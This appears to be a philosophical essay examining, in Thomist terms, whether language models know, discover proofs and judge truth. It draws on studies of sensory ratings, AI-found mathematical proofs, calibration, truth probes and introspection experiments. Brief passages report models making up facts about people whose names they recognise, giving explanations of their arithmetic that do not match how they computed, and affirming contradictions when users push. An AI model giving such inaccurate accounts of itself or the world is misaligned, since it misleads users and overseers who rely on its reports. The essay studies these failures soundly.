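Psychologists have measured how much of people's sensory knowledge a model can recover. Xu and colleagues used two sets of ratings. In one, 829 people rated words for qualities such as pleasantness and ease of imagining. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience things through each of six senses, including the sense of their own bodies, and through actions of five parts of the body. The researchers gave the same task to four models from 2023, using about 4,400 words such as "flower" and "justice". When they asked how much the model itself experienced something, the output kept stating that it had no body, so they asked how much human beings do.

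They then compared each model with individual people. The table gives the number of qualities for which they found no evidence that the model agreed with a person less than two people agreed with each other.

| Model | Training included images | General qualities (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Bodily actions (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| PaLM 2 | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
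| Gemini 1.0 | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Models did best on the questions that had least to do with the body. This fits Aquinas's view that knowledge which depends on a sense is hard to get without that sense, though the text-only models still had some success. Xu and colleagues suggest that people seldom describe their movements in writing, which would explain the poor results for actions without assuming that a model needs limbs to learn about them.

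GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for qualities that people associate with vision. The strength of that association accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and 26 per cent from PaLM to Gemini. The researchers see this as a sign that images helped. But the newer models differed from the older ones in other ways, and Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, which learned from text alone, performed about as well as GPT-4. Better training on text may therefore account for part of the improvement.

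A follow-up study makes it even harder to infer sensory contact from good ratings. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) started with GPT-4o-mini, a model that accepts images. Its ratings of how much people experience things by sight had a correlation of −0.08 with human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. They then trained it further on human ratings of English words, with no new pictures, sounds or movements. This raised the agreement between the model and people on which words are alike, across all the senses and actions, from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.577 for English words and also improved the scores for bodily actions, although the Dutch ratings covered only the senses. Training in a question-and-answer format helped much less.

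So a model can learn to report human experience far better without having any more of it, much as Aquinas's blind man could presumably learn to rate colour words. A poor score is also weak evidence that a model lacks contact with the things words name, since in the experiment human ratings of about 2,400 words were enough to correct most of the shortfall.

Chlapanis and colleagues tested 21 newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, less directly. They gave each model 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind. For "art", a person might mention a painting, a concert or a feeling of awe. The researchers sorted the answers into four types: sensation and movement, emotion and inner states, social life, and association with other words. Compared with people, the models produced too many word associations and too little emotion. The best model's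 correlation with people was about 0.37, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. In a second experiment, with 236 abstract words, the corresponding figures were 0.33 and 0.91, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

When the researchers asked the models directly how strongly 751 nouns relate to colour, touch, emotion and so on, the best model reached 0.76, against about 0.89 for people. The models evidently have much of the information but do not use it as people do when answering freely. This difference would make sense if people think of art by recalling particular paintings, as Aquinas's account of phantasms implies, and models do not. But it could also arise because developers train chatbots to give tidy, general answers, or because the people in the first experiment responded to German words, which the researchers gave to the models in English.

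### Would a camera be enough?

Lazzari concludes that chatbots cannot really predicate because they have no sources outside linguistic form. That described the text-trained systems he was discussing, but developers now train models on pictures and sound as well. Bender and Koller imagined a model that had learned from English text and a separate set of uncaptioned photographs. It could not answer "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?" because nothing in its training connected the words with the pictures. Models that learn from captioned pictures have that connection and can answer such questions.

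Augustine would add that pictures can be ambiguous too. If someone asks what walking is and a man gets up and walks, the questioner cannot tell whether "walking" means the movement, the speed or the distance. A video of the man leaves the same doubt, and a caption removes some of it. So a model, like a pupil, has to learn from words and things together.

*Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* argues that models which only receive pictures are limited in a different way, because they are passive. Newer systems also control robots, but records of movement are scarce and expensive, and often suit only one kind of robot. Software agents already act on some of the things they talk about. An agent can delete a file called "notes", list the folder's contents and find that the file is gone. Bender and Koller count computer file systems among the things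 outside language that people can mean, and people can only see or touch a file through a machine. When such an agent prints "notes is gone", it is hard to say what further contact a human user has with the file.

Puppies are different, because people do see and touch them. Aquinas would deny that a camera sees a puppy. Its sensor responds to a brown dog without turning brown, but that isn't enough for sight, since air also transmits colour without becoming coloured and does not see. He holds that sight is a power of a living animal's eye, and he follows Aristotle in saying that the eye of a corpse or a statue is an eye only in name. If knowing what a puppy is requires sensing one, it also requires a living sense power.

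It is less clear that all knowledge requires sensation. Aquinas's angels understand without senses, so humans need sensation because of how they are made, not because understanding itself requires it. A camera can also supply likenesses of particular things, as the senses do. A child who had seen puppies only in videos would still learn a good deal about what a puppy is. On Aquinas's account, that is because the child has an agent intellect to work on what appears on the screen. A Thomist who denies that a model with a camera can do the same therefore has to rely on its lack of an intellect, since the model is no longer limited to words.

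## Do new proofs show more than human writing contained?

Nobody can see or touch a polynomial, so a language model is at less of a disadvantage in mathematics than when it answers questions about puppies. This makes mathematics a good place to test Pakaluk's claim that models display only reasoning that people have already put into language. When a model proves a theorem that no person had proved, its training text cannot have contained the whole proof, but it may have contained every method the proof combines.

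Testing the claim requires separating what is new in a proof from what people had already written, such as the statement of the problem, the known lemmas and the general plan. AI systems proved many well-known conjectures in the autumn of 2026. For one of them, the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, specialists have published a detailed account of what was old and what was new.

### A conjecture about switches

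The conjecture goes back to a 2008 lecture by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and concerns polynomials whose variables are all 0 or 1. Physical Superintelligence (PSI) is the startup whose system found the proof. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) compares such a polynomial to a dial wired to on-off switches and gives an example with four of them:

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

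The influence of a switch is the change in *f* when someone flips it, squared and averaged over all settings. Flipping x₄ always changes *f* by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of x₃ is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes *f* only when x₂ is on, so its influence is half of 0.04, or 0.02, and the same goes for x₂. The degree of the polynomial is the largest number of switches multiplied together in any one term, here 2.

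Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if the dial always stays between 0 and 1, at least one switch has an influence of at least some fixed power of *v/d*, where *v* is the variance of the reading and *d* is the degree. The number of switches does not matter, even if there are billions. Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, gives the power as 7:

largest influence ≥ (v/d)⁷

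In the example, *v* is 0.0725, so the influence the theorem guarantees is less than a ten-billionth, far below the actual 0.25. But the earlier bounds for general polynomials shrank exponentially as the degree grew, so they were too weak for what Aaronson and Ambainis wanted to show about quantum computers.

A quantum computer that reads its input *T* times outputs yes with a probability given by a polynomial of degree at most 2*T*. An ordinary computer can estimate this probability by reading the most influential bit, fixing its value, and repeating until the rest of the polynomial hardly varies. The theorem limits how many readings this takes, so on most inputs a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer readings than an ordinary computer.

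### Three days of work by copies of a model

David Turturean, of PSI, chose the problem and built a "harness", software that runs many copies of a model and passes work between them. Copies of an unreleased Anthropic model searched for existing ideas, proposed and tested new ones, and supervised other copies. According to Turturean, AI models produced the mathematical statements in the paper.

According to the paper's timeline, before the system proposed any of the main statements, it had brought in a lemma by David Reimer and a related inequality by Jeff Kahn, Michael Saks and Clifford Smyth, and had set out to extend them. The first main statement it proposed was an inequality about influence, but it proved two others first. It had therefore picked out a useful target before it could prove it.

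The system had a complete proof on the third day, with a power of 22 instead of 7. PSI then had it work on related open problems, and while doing so it improved the power to 11 and then to 7.

Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, accepted both the main theorem and the version in Aaronson and Ambainis's original terms. This establishes that the proof is correct, but not where its ideas came from.

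### What people had already written

The proof depends on certificates. For example, suppose there are 1,024 committees with ten members each, and a motion passes if at least one committee votes for it unanimously. The ten votes of a unanimous committee are enough to certify that the motion passed. Certifying that it failed takes 1,024 votes, one against it from each committee. A *fractional* certificate gives each vote a weight, chosen so that nobody can change the result without changing votes that weigh at least 1 in total. Its size is the sum of the weights.

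In 2023, Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang proposed a way to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture using fractional certificates. Their plan relied on another conjecture, a simple case of which says that if one of the two answers has small certificates, some vote must be influential. The committees are a counterexample to this case. A certificate that the motion passed needs only 10 votes. But when everyone votes at random, changing one member's vote changes the result less than once in 1,000 times, because the other nine members of that committee must all be in favour and no other committee can be unanimous. With about a million committees of 20, a certificate needs only 20 votes, but the influence falls below one in a million.

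Turturean's paper contains this counterexample. It replaces Lovett and Zhang's conjecture with an inequality about pairs of inputs, one with each answer. A simpler inequality follows from that one and also takes both answers into account:

largest influence ≥ 4 × (average of 1/cost for "yes") × (average of 1/cost for "no")

Each average is over all inputs, with inputs that have the other answer counted as 0. For the committees of ten, the right-hand side is about 0.00009, and the true influence is about 0.0007.

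In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) explain the proof for specialists, base their version on this simpler inequality, and trace each step to earlier work. They had settled a special case a few months before, and neither PSI nor Anthropic paid them. Other people had already defined fractional certificates and shown that low-degree polynomials have small ones. A version of the inequality that uses the maximum certificate size instead of the average also follows from known results, but it is too weak to prove the conjecture. Blanc, Docter and colleagues consider the averaging to be the new ingredient.

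They also report that the hardest lemma strengthens Reimer's and has an entirely different proof. The lemma requires a rearrangement of the "yes" inputs that meets several conditions at once. A natural approach is to take a rearrangement that meets some of the conditions and repair it to meet the rest, but not all of these can be repaired. In a step that Blanc and colleagues call "magical", the proof adds up all the rearrangements, some with a plus sign and some with a minus sign. Many cancel out, and any that remains can be repaired.

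Another team's experience suggests that the missing inequality was not easy to find in the literature. Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder write in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026) that they had worked on a different route for four months with ChatGPT's help. They had ideas similar to those in their eventual proof but no substitute for Turturean's inequality. Within days of his announcement, they had completed their proof using a special case of it.

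So the proof extends known work, except for an inequality and an unusual argument for a lemma. A defender of Pakaluk can still say that people had already written about averages, plus and minus signs, and repairing an imperfect solution. But at that level of generality, almost no human proof contains new reasoning either. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, thinks people would very likely have proved the conjecture too, given some more years. If he is right, the proof was within reach of human methods even though human writing did not contain it.

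### Proofs of older and more famous problems

On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. They formalized it in Lean the next day, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little space is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians did not settle the three-dimensional case until 2025, so the models had no finished proof to retrieve for higher dimensions.

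Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Anthropic's models proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis in November, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. A few days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the two proofs give different bounds, so they are not copies of a single argument.

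A result about multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) is harder to explain on the store view. The school method for two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*³ multiplications. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen showed that an exponent below 3 is enough, and computer scientists have looked for the smallest possible exponent ever since. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues often told him with extreme confidence that it was 2, but OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4.

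The store view can explain why a model prints "Newborn puppies cannot see" by saying that the true sentence fits best with what people have written. That explanation fails here, because a model that reproduced the prevailing opinion would have answered 2. A model that only repeated the literature on certificates would have repeated Lovett and Zhang's false conjecture.

### Conclusions in their principles, like plants in seeds

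Defenders of the store view can reply that the training text contained the axioms of mathematics, and that the theorem follows from them. Aquinas has a similar view of knowledge in general. In *Question Eleven*, he writes that people start with "seeds" of knowledge, which are self-evident principles and first concepts such as being and unity, and that these already contain everything people learn later. People make discoveries by applying the principles to some definite matter, drawing conclusions, and then drawing further conclusions from those.

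If this reply worked, it would apply equally to human mathematicians. Reimer's lemma also follows from axioms that were in print long before he proved it, but nobody would say that earlier writers had already done his reasoning. Aquinas holds that someone who moves from general principles to a particular conclusion acquires knowledge, even though the principles already contained the conclusion potentially.

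Aquinas draws a more useful distinction in the same article. A pupil has his own power to learn, as a sick body has its own power to heal, but air, in the physics of the time, can become fire only if fire acts on it. A printed list of axioms is more like the air, because it yields no theorems unless someone works on it.

So something other than the text must have drawn the theorem out of the axioms. Turturean had only the conjecture, and the system came up with the plan of the proof. A defender could still say that Turturean drew out the theorem, using the system as his instrument, but Aquinas's craftsman has the plan of the couch in mind before he picks up the axe.

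A Thomist has a better reply, which does not depend on whether the theorem is new. *Question Eleven* also holds that people come to know conclusions by knowing principles, not by knowing signs. On this view, a model that handles axioms only as signs does not know what follows from them, even if its proof is original and entirely its own work.

### Old concepts in new places

Klima allows machines more originality than Pakaluk does. He grants that a machine can combine existing concepts in new ways but denies that it can form new simple concepts, which he thinks a mind must abstract from things. The Aaronson–Ambainis proof stays within that limit, since people had already introduced fractional certificates and the system found a new inequality about them.

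OpenAI's large release of 6 October is another example. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems, of which OpenAI lists 63 per cent as fully solved. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, so most needed a general argument rather than one clever example. The mathematician Roman Sauer found a trick of his own in two of the solutions, which replace a curved space with an object from a quite different branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he calls the solutions "deeply creative" and says that the two problems could hardly be further apart. The solutions applied a trick devised by people to problems on which it had not been used before.

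A stronger counterexample to Klima would be a definition from an AI proof that mathematicians accept as a new concept. There does not yet seem to be a clear case, but this absence is weak evidence for his view, because mathematicians have had little time to study the proofs. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes of "clever new ideas" in the October papers that people have yet to understand, and some of those may turn out to be more than new combinations. Developers also set these systems to settle problems that people had already stated, which gave the systems little chance to introduce new concepts.

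Mathematics may also be the wrong place to test Klima's claim. A group is a set with an operation that satisfies a few rules, and anyone who knows what sets and operations are can understand the definition. By Klima's standard, the concept of a group is a combination of earlier concepts, although mathematicians regard it as one of the great new ideas of the nineteenth century. If machines can form any concept of this kind, his limit allows them most of modern mathematics. It excludes only the basic concepts, such as being and unity, that Aquinas thinks people get from things they have sensed.

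### Training that rewards correct answers

Pakaluk's claim is most plausible for training on prediction, which adjusts a model to match what people wrote. Training on checkable answers instead favours whatever gives the right answer, even if it follows no pattern in any textbook.

People choose the problem and write the program that checks the answer, but they do not decide which answer is correct, such as whether 48,213,907 is divisible by 3. A model trained this way could learn methods that nobody has put into words, and Pakaluk's claim would be false of those methods.

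It is hard to tell how much this kind of training contributed to the Aaronson–Ambainis proof. Aaronson says he does not know what the harness did and what the model did. Even knowing that would not show what the model got from text and what it got from later training.

A Thomist can also accept that training produces new methods but deny that the model understands them. Bees build hexagonal cells, which enclose a given area with the least wall, without having proved that hexagons are best. Evolution favoured the bees that built well, as training favours the attempts that succeed. The comparison shows that a good method need not come from anyone's understanding, but it is less convincing for a system that also wrote down a proof.

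### Problems that the models did not solve

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 major open problems, according to Leech and colleagues, so the 372 in the October release are fewer than one in ten. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and 14 others needed repairs, which is normal in research mathematics. The versions of ChatGPT that helped Huffstutler and colleagues did not find the missing inequality.

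A defender of the store view can say that the models succeeded only where the literature already contained nearly all the pieces of the proof. To show this, someone would have to compare the problems the models solved with the ones they didn't. The models' failures alone would not show this, since human mathematicians also fail at most open problems.

Success in mathematics may also depend on quick feedback. A program can check a step in a formal proof almost at once, while testing an idea about the cause of a disease may take years and still give an unclear result. The new proofs are therefore weak evidence of a general power of discovery like the one Aquinas attributes to human reason. But a model's failure at some problems is a poor reason to deny that it understands the ones it solves.

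### Finding a proof and understanding it

A program could produce new theorems without any intelligence. It could generate every possible string of symbols, pass each one to Lean, and keep those that Lean accepted. Given unlimited time, it would prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, and nobody would say it understood polynomials. So a new and correct proof is not enough to show understanding.

No real computer could find a long proof by trying every possible string of symbols, because with 100 different symbols there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of only 1,000 characters. A system that finds a long new proof in three days must have some way of distinguishing promising steps from hopeless ones, and it cannot have got this ability by looking up the proof. The new proofs are therefore good evidence that these systems do more than retrieve what people wrote. They apply general methods to problems where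 nobody had applied them successfully.

Mathematicians distinguish having a correct proof from understanding it. Aaronson was confident that the proof of his conjecture was correct, because Lean had checked it and other experts had gone through it, but he said he had not yet understood it. Reading the Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take more than a year and a half, and the reader might still not see why the hypothesis is true.

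PSI's system did some of what people do when they see why a theorem is true. It strengthened its own result twice, and its paper shows where Lovett and Zhang's plan goes wrong. These are better signs of understanding than novelty, because they involve knowing which parts of an argument matter. But they are still further correct derivations. For Aquinas, someone understands a proof only if they see that the conclusion follows from principles that are evident to them. A derivation can be new, correct and useful even if nothing in the system that produced it sees this.

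## Does a model judge that what it says is true?

A mathematician who sees that a theorem follows from evident principles judges that it is true. Aquinas holds that people know truth only in judgments, so having the right concepts is not enough. A child could have the concepts of a dog and of sleep without knowing whether the dog in the yard is asleep.

### Having a likeness and knowing that it fits

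Aquinas defines truth as the conformity of an intellect with a thing. In *Question 16* of the first part of the *Summa*, he distinguishes conforming to a thing from knowing that one conforms to it. The older English translation of *Whether truth resides only in the intellect composing and dividing?* gives the principle as "to know this conformity is to know truth". A child who sees a brown dog has a likeness of it in her sight, but she cannot know by sight alone how the dog compares with what she perceives. The intellect can know this, though not just by conceiving what a dog is. It first knows truth when it judges that the thing is as it conceives it to be.

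Article 3 of *Question One*, from *On Truth*, explains why truth in the mind requires a judgment. Nothing can conform to itself, so conformity requires two distinct things. A concept, like what sight receives, is only a likeness of something outside the mind. A judgment is the intellect's own contribution, because affirming and denying happen in the mind, not in the thing judged. When a child judges that a dog is asleep, the child's mind has something of its own that can match the dog or fail to. Even a definition is true or false only because of a judgment it implies. For example, "an animal that cannot sense anything" is a false definition because it implies that some animal cannot sense anything.

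Lonergan separates combining concepts from affirming the combination. The question "Can newborn puppies see?" combines puppies with sight but affirms nothing. To judge the answer, a person has to grasp that there are sufficient grounds for it. On Lonergan's reading of Aquinas, people do this by tracing the answer back to what they have sensed and to first principles, such as the principle of non-contradiction. The word of a reliable authority can also be enough, so a teacher can judge that newborn puppies cannot see because vets say so. Probability alone, however high, justifies only an opinion.

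A sentence in an encyclopedia combines a subject with a predicate, but nothing in the book affirms the combination. The same sentence could appear in a list of common mistakes, and the writer's judgment would determine whether it was being affirmed. A model can output "Newborn puppies can see" as an answer, as a line in a story or as an example of a false sentence. If the model judges, something inside it should distinguish the answer from the story and the example.

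In article 9, Aquinas says that the intellect knows truth by reflecting on its own act and on how that act relates to the thing. To do this, it must know the nature of the act, and therefore its own nature as a power, which is to conform to things. He calls this a complete return. A sense returns only partway, because it knows that it senses but does not know its own nature. It can therefore be right about a colour without knowing that it is right. Fire does not even know that it is heating, because it senses nothing. Aquinas takes his explanation of the limit on the senses from Avicenna, who argued that a sense works through a bodily organ, which cannot come between the sense and itself.

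Lonergan denies that every judgment requires working out what an intellect is. A child can judge that the dog is asleep without having done so. Lonergan thinks article 9 describes how people can establish that they are able to know truth, while an ordinary judgment needs only a grasp of sufficient grounds. A fair test of whether a model judges should therefore be one that a child's judgments would pass.

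### Pakaluk on contradiction

In a June 2026 talk to the Pontifical Academy of St. Thomas Aquinas, Pakaluk considers what happens when people find that their own judgments conflict. He imagines a devout Protestant who believes that Scripture alone is the rule of faith. Someone points out that Scripture does not support this rule and cannot settle which writings count as Scripture. The believer can stop thinking about the problem, trust that so many admirable Christians must be right, or spend months or years investigating. Pakaluk thinks that each response changes the believer's character, and that none of them consists of more training or better prediction of what other people would say.

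Pakaluk thinks a model cannot genuinely contradict itself, because it only predicts the speech of people who understand. He thinks this fits a modern tradition that treats a contradiction as a fault in a system. When Bertrand Russell told Gottlob Frege about a contradiction in Frege's logic, Frege replied that arithmetic was tottering, not that he himself needed purifying, whereas Plato would have expected him to be ashamed. Pakaluk gives six considerations to explain this older attitude, and pairs each with something he thinks AI lacks.

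| Consideration | A contradiction in a person | What Pakaluk says about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty | Ugly and shameful, like singing out of tune | It cannot discern beauty, and no community can shame it |
| Structure | A base on which nothing will stand | It will affirm a contradiction if the user requires one |
| Character | A sign of boastfulness and poor self-knowledge | It has no gap between what it should sense about itself and how it represents itself |
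| Life | A flaw that can make a whole life senseless | It has no life, only separate sessions |
| Purpose of reason | Falsehood in a mind made for truth | Its only goal is to predict the next token |
| Being of reason | Destroys the principle on which all reasoning depends | Prompts can lead it to assert a contradiction, so nothing makes it avoid one |

The points about beauty and character and the claim that contradiction destroys reason are philosophical. No experiment could show that contradictions are ugly. These points also concern more than judgment, since a child can judge that a dog is asleep without ever feeling ashamed of a mistake. But Pakaluk relies on three claims about how models work that anyone can check.

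Predicting the next token is not a model's only goal, because later training uses checkable answers, and a solution that contradicts itself usually fails. This training gives the model the aim of answering correctly, much as a thermometer has the aim of showing the right temperature. Pakaluk is therefore wrong about this training when he denies that AI has any aim at truth "imposed by art", meaning by its makers. He can still reply that the aim belongs to the makers, and that a thermometer judges nothing.

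Chatbots still usually run in separate sessions. But some agents now work on one task for days and keep notes for later use, so an unnoticed contradiction early on can spoil everything that follows. A file of notes is hardly a life in Pakaluk's sense, but judgment may not require such a life, because someone with severe amnesia can still judge that a dog is asleep.

Pakaluk claims that an AI will affirm a contradiction on request, but he cites only his own experience and doesn't name the model or give the number of attempts. The claim is easy to believe, since a model will also write lines for a character who talks nonsense. But a novelist will do that too, and a mathematician who argues by contradiction writes one down on purpose, knowing which lines she is asserting and which she is only supposing. Aquinas, in a passage that Lonergan quotes, follows Aristotle in holding that nobody can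 believe both sides of a contradiction at once, so people who utter one do not really believe it either.

Researchers could run a better test by hiding a contradiction in a long task. They could then see whether the model found it, which statement it gave up, and whether it kept to that choice. The system that proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture did something similar when it found a counterexample to Lovett and Zhang's plan. Even success on such a test would not settle whether the model judges, since the proof checker Lean rejects faulty proofs and nobody thinks that Lean judges.

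In *Dignity vs. consciousness*, Meghan Sullivan (2026) distinguishes people from machines by truth rather than by contradiction. She contrasts processing information with grasping truth, goodness and beauty as objective features of reality. Aquinas would add that goodness is in things, while truth is primarily in the intellect. Grasping the truth about a dog therefore means knowing that one's thought fits the dog, which is different from perceiving another of its features, such as its colour. Sullivan's contrast is close to Aquinas's distinction between having a likeness of a thing and knowing that the likeness fits. Using it to classify models, however, requires some way to tell whether a model only has the likeness or also knows that it fits.

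Pope Leo XIV writes in his 2026 encyclical, quoted in Santa Clara University's *Do you think you understand AI consciousness*, that AI systems have no moral conscience because they "do not judge good and evil". Whether they judge what is true is a separate question, because a system could lack moral judgment and still judge that a dog is asleep.

### Confidence and inner signs of truth

People who judge well are more confident in claims they have better grounds for. Researchers test models for something similar, called calibration. In a well-calibrated model, for example, about 80 of every 100 answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities for multiple-choice answers closely matched its accuracy after it was trained to predict text, but less closely after further training.

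A model can also decline to answer. In September 2025, OpenAI published results for two of its models on short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The two models got almost the same number right, but GPT-5-thinking-mini made far fewer errors because it left about half the questions unanswered. Withholding assent when the grounds are poor is part of judging well, so declining to answer is more like judgment than giving a well-calibrated probability is. A weather program can be right about 80 per cent of the time when it forecasts an 80 per cent chance of rain, without judging whether it will rain tomorrow. On Lonergan's account, even a person who had only such a probability would have an opinion. However, a model may decline to answer simply because training rewarded it for declining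 in similar cases.

Other researchers look for signs of truth inside the model. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues published a method that uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They trained a small program, called a probe, to read a model's internal activity and assign probabilities such that

p(statement) + p(negation) ≈ 1

Training also penalised the probe for giving both statements a probability of one half, but used no labels showing which statements were true. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe picked the right answer about 4 percentage points more often than the models did when asked directly. It stayed accurate even when prompts led the models to give wrong answers.

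A model can carry information about what is true while it prints something false, so what it prints on request is weaker evidence of what it treats as true. But the probe used to find this information looks only for consistency, and other things are consistent in the same way, such as what a typical writer would affirm and deny. Even a pattern that tracked truth perfectly would fit the facts only as accurate sight does, and the model might contain nothing that registered that it did.

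Lindsey and colleagues found a mechanism closer to a check in their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline a question are active by default, and features for a familiar name suppress them. If the model recognizes a person's name but has little information about them, it can make something up. Because the mechanism responds to familiarity, it is a poor test of whether the model has grounds for its answer.

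### Can a model report its own states?

Aquinas grants that even sense knows that it senses. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which Anthropic released in October 2025, tested whether models have any comparable access to their own states. A model's statements about itself are weak evidence, because its training text is full of people describing their thoughts. Lindsey therefore altered the model's internal activity and then asked the model about it.

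The pattern for "bread", for example, is the model's activity when a user asks about bread minus its average activity for other words. Lindsey told Claude Opus 4.1 that researchers might inject a thought, added such a pattern to its activity, and asked whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about. A response counted as a success only if it claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept and named the right concept. With 50 concepts, the model succeeded about 20 per cent of the time under the best conditions. In 100 trials with nothing added, it never claimed to detect a thought. The added patterns also did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no.

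Most trials failed. In one, with the pattern for "ocean" added, the model denied detecting a thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm. Lindsey warns that the model may have invented the vivid descriptions that accompany some successes. In Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, he says the ability "emerged without training". He evidently means training for this task, since base models had no net success and he concludes that later training is important to bring out the ability.

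Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to judgment because it involves a comparison. He inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation where it made no sense. When asked, the model said the word was an accident. When he also added the pattern for bread to the model's activity before that point, the model accepted the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended partly on whether the word matched an earlier internal state. Aquinas says that conformity needs two things. The two things compared here are a word and a state of the model, whereas judging truth would mean comparing a thought about bread with bread.

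*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports a repeat of the injection test on two large open models, Qwen and Llama, with 821 concepts. At the most favourable layer, Qwen claimed to detect a thought in 53.9 per cent of its usable responses and Llama in 31.7 per cent. Neither model named the right concept more than 14 per cent of the time at any layer, and neither claimed detection when nothing had been added. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 per cent were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and then guess.

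Lederman and Mahowald also found that the results depend heavily on the question. Under one of the more favourable settings, the altered Qwen said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so the researchers still think the detection is real.

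The evidence on whether models register the content of an added pattern is mixed. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that a smaller Qwen model carried between 0.52 and 1.66 bits of information about which of nine concepts researchers had added. Identifying the concept every time would take log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. Lederman and Mahowald object that adding a concept makes a model more likely to mention it, whether or not the model has recognised it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a related worry, called causal bypassing, that an alteration might produce a correct report without acting through the state the report describes.

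In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed three small models ten labelled words, added a pattern at one word or at none, and asked which word had been altered. They scored only the first token of the answer, not a free-form response, so the models could not get clues from their own text.

| Model | Found the altered word | Said "none" when nothing was altered |
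|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Guessing among the ten positions would find the altered word 10 per cent of the time. The researchers used only the concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, so the models would probably do worse with arbitrary ones. Random patterns of the same strength did not produce the effect.

Zou and colleagues also found some of the parts of the model responsible for these reports. A group of 32 attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens, affects whether the model reports any change, and one or two heads in a later layer help select the position. When the researchers restored the 32 heads to their normal state, the model tended to answer "none" even though the later heads still had information about the position. So these reports have a definite internal cause and are not just imitations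 of how people talk about their thoughts.

In Aquinas's terms, these experiments could establish at most something like the senses' incomplete return to themselves. A model sometimes registers that its state has changed, as sight registers that it is seeing. None of the experiments tests whether the model knows that its state fits the world.

### What could count as judging?

Lonergan's account suggests that a Thomist could check whether a model changes its answer when, and only when, the grounds for it change, as someone who judges on sufficient grounds should. Suppose a model has given the boiling point of water in Ostrel as about 91 °C, and the user then explains that the town is really at 1,600 metres. The model should revise the figure to about 95 °C and keep the general rule about altitude. If the user merely insists that the answer is 80 °C, the model should not change its figure.

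Passing this test would be good evidence that the model's answers depend on reasons, but a spreadsheet with the right formula also recalculates when someone corrects the altitude. A Thomist could therefore also require that the reasons a model gives be the ones that produced its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku failed this requirement when it described carrying the 1, because it had added the numbers another way.

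Concept injection could make the test stricter. If researchers found a pattern that made a model more confident in an answer, they could add it without giving the model any new evidence. A system that only carries a level of confidence would become more confident, while one that checks its grounds should report that it has no good reason for its confidence, or at least refuse to assert the answer. People often fail this kind of test too, since repetition alone makes a claim seem more believable to them. An occasional failure therefore would not show that a model never judges.

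Whether any behaviour could show that a model knows truth as the intellect does depends on article 9. If only an immaterial power can make a complete return, and a model is wholly material, no behaviour could show this. Good behaviour would also give little support to Lemoine's suggestion that God might give a machine an intellect, since a machine without one might behave the same way.

Much therefore depends on Avicenna's claim that an organ cannot come between a sense and itself. The heads that Zou and colleagues found are one part of a material system responding to the state of another part. A Thomist can answer that this is not a return to oneself, since nothing registers the state of those heads, and any part added to do so would have a state that went unregistered in turn. But human reflection also proceeds one act at a time. Elsewhere in the *Summa*, Aquinas says that understanding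 a stone is one act and understanding that one understands it is another. If a series of acts is enough for reflection in people, the difference between people and models must lie in the power that performs the acts, and a series of outputs does not reveal that power.

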